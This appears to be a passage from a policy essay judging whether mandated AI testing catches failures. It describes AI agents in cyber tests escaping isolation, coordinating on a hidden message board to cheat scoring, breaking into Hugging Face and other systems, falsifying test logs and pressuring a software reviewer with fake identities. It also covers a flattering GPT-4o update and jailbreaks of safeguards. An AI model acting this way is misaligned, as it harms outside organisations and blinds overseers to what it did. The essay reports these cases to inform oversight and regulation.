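Ideally, researchers would compare similar developers, some with a duty to test and mitigate and some without, and count the serious failures in each group. They would need to know about every failure, public or not, and how much testing or use it took to produce each one. A regulator could also plant known flaws in a model and record how many a company's red team finds and how many the company then repairs.

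Little or no evidence of this kind exists for AI, because there are only a handful of leading developers, they differ in far more than their testing, and the main duties are too recent to have a track record. Prevented harms are also invisible. If the invented provider keeps holding its release, no statistic will record the 46 or so users a year whom the model would otherwise have helped with an attack. If it released a repaired model and no attack followed, that might only mean that nobody tried.

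Companies also choose what to publish. Most accounts of flaws caught in testing come from developers, who have more reason to publicise flaws they have fixed than those they haven't. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al.) describes an "evidence dilemma" for lawmakers, who may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. It presents California's SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma, because the law makes companies disclose more. But according to the state, the break-in at Hugging Face fell below the law's reporting threshold, so most of what the public knows about it comes from the companies involved and from investigators to whom OpenAI gave access.

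Good evidence is easier to define for a single incident. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address the cause. Few public accounts of incidents contain this information.

### Failures caught

In July 2025, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. A skilled attacker could have taken control of that computer for the session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI at first believed the flaws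 were useless to attackers and realised otherwise only after further analysis, so a team with only three days might have dismissed them as harmless.

The UK's AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It produced more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed how it configured the product and enforced its policies, and retrained some of its filters. OpenAI reports that AISI thinks the safeguards became substantially stronger. Towards the end of the testing, developing an attack that beat all of the safeguards set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker.

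Both institutes also tested early versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to stop universal jailbreaks. One jailbreak they developed led Anthropic to restructure the safeguard instead of just blocking that attack. Ranking design above later protection calls for this kind of response. Testing has continued, including AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 and CAISI's tests of the filters on Claude Fable 5.

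These cases are the best evidence that red-teaming finds real flaws and gets them repaired. They are weaker evidence that the legal duties do the same, because the arrangements were voluntary and the testers had unusual access. OpenAI gave AISI unprotected versions of its models and the reasoning of its monitoring systems, and switched off account bans during the tests. OpenAI points out that real attackers would have none of these advantages, so they might never have found some of the flaws.

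The results are also evidence about the companies' own testing, which is what most of the laws require. OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of internal and external testing of its biological safeguards, and Anthropic has its own red team and bug bounties. The UK AI Security Institute has still found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

Anthropic itself caught a different kind of danger in Claude Mythos Preview, which did much better than earlier models on many tests and whose skill at cyberattacks worried the company. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make the model generally available and instead gave access to selected organisations that use it to secure important software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). When Anthropic later expanded the programme, it said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release.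 Two months after restricting Mythos Preview, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with new filters.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction, so it resulted more from the judgement of the people in charge than from a threshold. Nobody knows how many attacks it prevented. Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Still, the restriction is one of the clearest public examples of a costly decision that followed from test results.

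### Failures missed

A failure can get past a company because nobody listed the risk, nobody tested for it, nobody noticed the signs, or nobody acted on them. Each cause needs a different fix.

| Failure | Risk listed? | Tested? | Signs seen? | Acted on in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Yes | No launch test for flattery | Yes, some testers felt uneasy | No |
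| Grok's sexualised images, early 2026 | Yes, in the usage policy | Not publicly known | Yes, similar fakes in 2025 | No |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Internet access, yes; cooperation between agents, apparently not | Not publicly known | Yes, in May, June and early July | Only in part |
| Anthropic's four incidents, 2026 | Partly, from milder cases | Not in a comparable situation | Not until a review in July | No |

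#### The flattering update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, reinforced their anger and doubts, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reported that its automated tests had looked good and that users in a trial had liked the new version, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update despite these concerns and later called this the wrong decision.

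OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged flattery, but no test before launch measured it. A file on this release could therefore have shown every planned test complete and every result positive. OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. The second change matters more, because the next problem will probably be something else that nobody has a test for. Numerical pass marks also tend to crowd out warnings that nobody has measured.

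#### Grok's images

From late December 2025, users of X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photos, and Grok often did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X restricted the feature to paying subscribers on January 9 and a few days later announced measures to block such edits of real people.

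xAI, which makes Grok, had listed the risk, since its usage policy prohibited pornographic images of real people. There had been a warning too. In August 2025, The Verge reported that Grok's video tool had produced nude fakes of the singer Taylor Swift. Whether anyone tested the new feature for this before launch isn't publicly known, and regulators have been asking. The two numerical pass marks in xAI's Framework at the time concerned weapons questions and dishonesty, so the company could have met both while this was going on.

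This was the easiest of these failures to foresee and to design out. A tester could have found it with one photo and one sentence. The first restriction barely counts as a mitigation, because anyone who paid could still use the harmful function.

#### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had the first signs of trouble about six weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. In May 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart during training began leaving each other messages on an internal server. By May 26, some had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed both problems around that time.

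On June 27, a security monitor raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The server broke down on July 4, and the next day responders found that the agents had been controlling it. They took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and allowed testing to resume on July 7.

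Agents were back on the internet a day later. Between July 11 and 13, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. The alert that finally led to an investigation came on July 19, according to OpenAI's technical report, three days after Hugging Face had announced a breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that by then, agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

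OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders of the July 5 response did not understand what the agents' communication meant and did not know about the message board, although others at the company did. OpenAI's monitors, logs and on-call staff all worked to some extent, but the company apparently had no rule that a test must stop when agents get out of it, whatever the person on call thinks.

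The design of the test contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded agents during training for getting around a task's limits, which may have encouraged this behavior. A reviewer of the test design could have asked beforehand what a very persistent model would do with a task it could not solve.

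OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged many of the agents' actions. That may be true, but OpenAI had switched some safeguards off to measure the models' full abilities, as the EU's Code of Practice also expects in some tests. The duty to test therefore creates a risk, which a provider should list in its risk register like any other, with an owner and a limit.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It shut down the model that had done most of the damage, isolated its tests more strictly, and spent more on monitoring models' reasoning. It also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

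#### What METR could establish

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents mainly sought information about the test's scoring that would let them cheat. OpenAI says its scoring did not include the check they were trying to fool.

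OpenAI set the period under investigation and agreed with the investigators on seven questions, which covered what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training or whether the planned repairs would be effective. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of who saw which warning and why nobody stopped the test, the questions that matter most for judging the company's process.

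The investigators disclosed other limits. They first received about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and they substantially revised their findings after receiving a broader set of 1,196. They could not question the main model. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the text because there was so much of it. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them.

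Agents had falsified entries in about 7 percent of the records. The ones the investigators found were small trials and easy to spot, but they show that a test log is weak evidence if the model under test can alter it. An auditor should ask where a company stores its logs and whether the model could write to them.

#### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and reported the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six runs, models that were supposed to have no internet access had reached real systems belonging to three organisations. In one incident, models got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed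 the activity.

In his letter, Rep. Casar asked whether these three incidents were the only ones. The search had missed some records, and Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, while assembling material for METR. It then screened about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it wrote that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, because a faulty set-up had left internet access open and the models mistook real targets for part of the exercise. Its later assessment found that the models had explained away strong evidence that the targets were real, and that some models had been reckless. Anthropic conceded that it had made overly strong claims about what its models believed. A regulator who closed the case in July would have recorded a wrong or incomplete cause.

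Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed any sign of behaviour this serious. They had identified Mythos Preview's abilities in April, but it is harder to test how a model will behave in an unfamiliar situation than what it can do. Running the existing tests more often would hardly have helped. The behaviour occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, so another 1,000 similar runs would have had only about a 4 percent chance of producing a case.

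The problem became obvious when Anthropic built a better test scenario, with no solution inside the permitted area. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of attempts, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30 percent. Anthropic now runs such tests before release, and METR has an agreement to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. This inquiry could go deeper than the one at OpenAI because METR can examine records from outside the incident period and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information.

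#### A government tester's own incident

AISI had an incident too, discovered when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test on July 28, 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. Nine of the 10 runs involved Claude Mythos 5, out of 43 runs with that model.

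AISI had deliberately left internet access open. It had judged this acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun on July 25. Nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself, so the alert came from general security monitoring.

Nobody reopened this old decision, and the institution had no product to sell, so commercial pressure can't fully explain such failures. If somebody had read it, a risk register entry such as "reopen if the model gets much better at cyberattacks" might have prevented this one.

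### Evidence from other rules about process

The incidents show how testing fails but not whether a legal duty to test improves matters. Older rules offer some evidence on that.

#### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has enforced a law on automated hiring tools since July 2023. Employers that use such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, and they must publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 students look for these documents at 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

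The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the duty covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is violating the law or is exempt.

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller found that the city department responsible for enforcing the rules on hiring tools had missed potential violations. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The department had mostly waited for complaints and received two in two years. When the auditors called the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, three quarters of their calls never reached the department.

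The problem of scope only partly carries over, because a developer can't easily deny that it trained a model above 10^26 operations. The lesson about complaints carries over better, because victims often don't know that anything went wrong. A rejected applicant rarely knows that a tool was biased, and two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed the intrusions, so a regulator that waits for victims to come forward will miss most failures. The AI Office can demand documents without a complaint, but it has few people to read them.

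Even full compliance with New York's law would not have shown that hiring became fairer, because the law sets no limit on how biased a tool may be. An employer may publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

#### Planning rules for toxic chemicals

The best measurements come from pollution control. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, 14 American states began requiring factories to study their use of toxic chemicals and write a plan to reduce it. Factories generally did not have to carry out the plan, so these laws are a fairly direct test of whether compulsory planning helps by itself.

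Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, compared factories in these states with similar ones elsewhere, before and after the rules. Those with a planning duty cut their reported releases by nearly 30 percent more. After about six years, she could no longer detect a difference. One plausible explanation is that factories found cheap savings when they wrote their first plan and had fewer left to find in later ones.

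The figures may overstate the decline, which is a concern for anyone who relies on companies' own reports. Factories had to report a chemical only if they used more than a set amount. In a later study of Massachusetts, Bennear estimated that up to 40 percent of the apparent decline there could have come from factories that dropped below this limit and stopped reporting.

A 30 percent effect from a paperwork duty is impressive and counts against the view that such rules never work, but it probably overstates what to expect in AI. Using less solvent saves a factory money, so a plan could pay for itself, whereas a stronger filter uses more computing power and annoys customers. Factory managers could also track their progress in pounds of chemicals released. The effect may fade less in AI, because each new model brings new risks and new inexpensive fixes. But it would fade in the same way if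 a developer copied last year's risk assessment for this year's model.

#### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

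In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft. BAE had left more than 40 percent of the hazards open and more than 30 percent unclassified, yet gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ failed to check BAE's work properly. Everybody involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the safety case as a way to document that belief.

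The process had all the formal safeguards, including a hazard list, an outside reviewer and customer sign-off, but they did not help because nobody expected the work to find any problems. The same problem can arise in AI, where a developer may assume that a new model is safe because the last one caused no trouble. The Code's exception for "similarly safe" models encourages that assumption. The hypothetical provider's file would also look complete to someone who checked only that the tables were there and did not ask about the untested response time.

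One disaster can't show how often safety cases fail, and investigators study the cases that failed. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but have them be shorter, easier to understand and written by people who know the aircraft. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that authors would look for danger instead of arguing that there was none.

### How companies' practice compares

In the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts graded eight AI companies' safety practices on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud received grades in the D range. No company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of far more capable systems.

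The gap between the top three companies and the rest matches what their public reports contain, but the index partly measures willingness to publish, so a company that tests well but publishes little gets a poor grade. The institute also campaigns for much stricter limits on AI, although it leaves the grading to the panel. The grades were given before the incidents of 2026 and did not predict them, since the two companies with the best grades were the ones whose models broke into other organisations' systems.

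That comparison is less damning than it sounds, because Anthropic found its incidents by searching test records it had kept. According to Axios, Meta has also disclosed that one of its models hacked real systems during testing. Other developers may have had similar incidents but not looked for them. Counting disclosed incidents would therefore penalize the companies that search hardest. To compare developers, a regulator would first have to make all of them search.

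### Security theatre

The security expert Bruce Schneier popularised the term "security theatre" for measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. Feffer and colleagues applied it to AI red-teaming in 2024. They consider red-teaming useful but think presenting it as an answer to every risk comes close to theatre, since companies choose what to test, how hard to try and what to disclose.

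Majumdar and colleagues add that red teams focus on the model and neglect everything around it. They want red teams to also examine how a system's parts might interact unexpectedly, and what people did or failed to do that could cause a failure in real conditions. The incidents of 2026 support their view. A faulty connection, a shared server and a decision by on-call staff mattered as much as anything inside a model, and testing with hostile prompts would not have revealed them.

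Defenders can point to the flaws that CAISI and AISI found, which had real consequences and were repaired by the companies. They can also point out that no test catches everything. Majumdar and colleagues accept this, and they don't expect an organisation to fix every problem its red team finds.

The stored records are better evidence that these processes catch real failures. Nobody outside Anthropic had noticed its four incidents, and without the records they would probably have stayed unknown. The earliest was about seven months old when the company found it. OpenAI could reconstruct the advice of June 27 because its staff had documented the alert. A company that only wanted to look safe would have been better off deleting the logs. Documentation made it possible to find these failures and learn who had known what, though it did not prevent them.

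The critics are right about reports that record only that a company tested its model, and about rules that require nothing more. They go too far if they conclude that testing and documentation achieve little. The clearest difference between the successes and the failures is whether a warning could stop anything. CAISI's findings went directly to people who could change the product. The GPT-4o testers and the team that saw agents on the internet in May had no such power, or nobody with that power listened.

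Regulators could ask each developer to list, with dates and names, every case in the past year in which a test result or an employee's objection delayed, changed or stopped a release or an experiment. This would be easier to check than a failure rate is to judge. A developer with no cases to list would have to explain why. The provider in the invented example could list its chief risk officer's refusal to sign.
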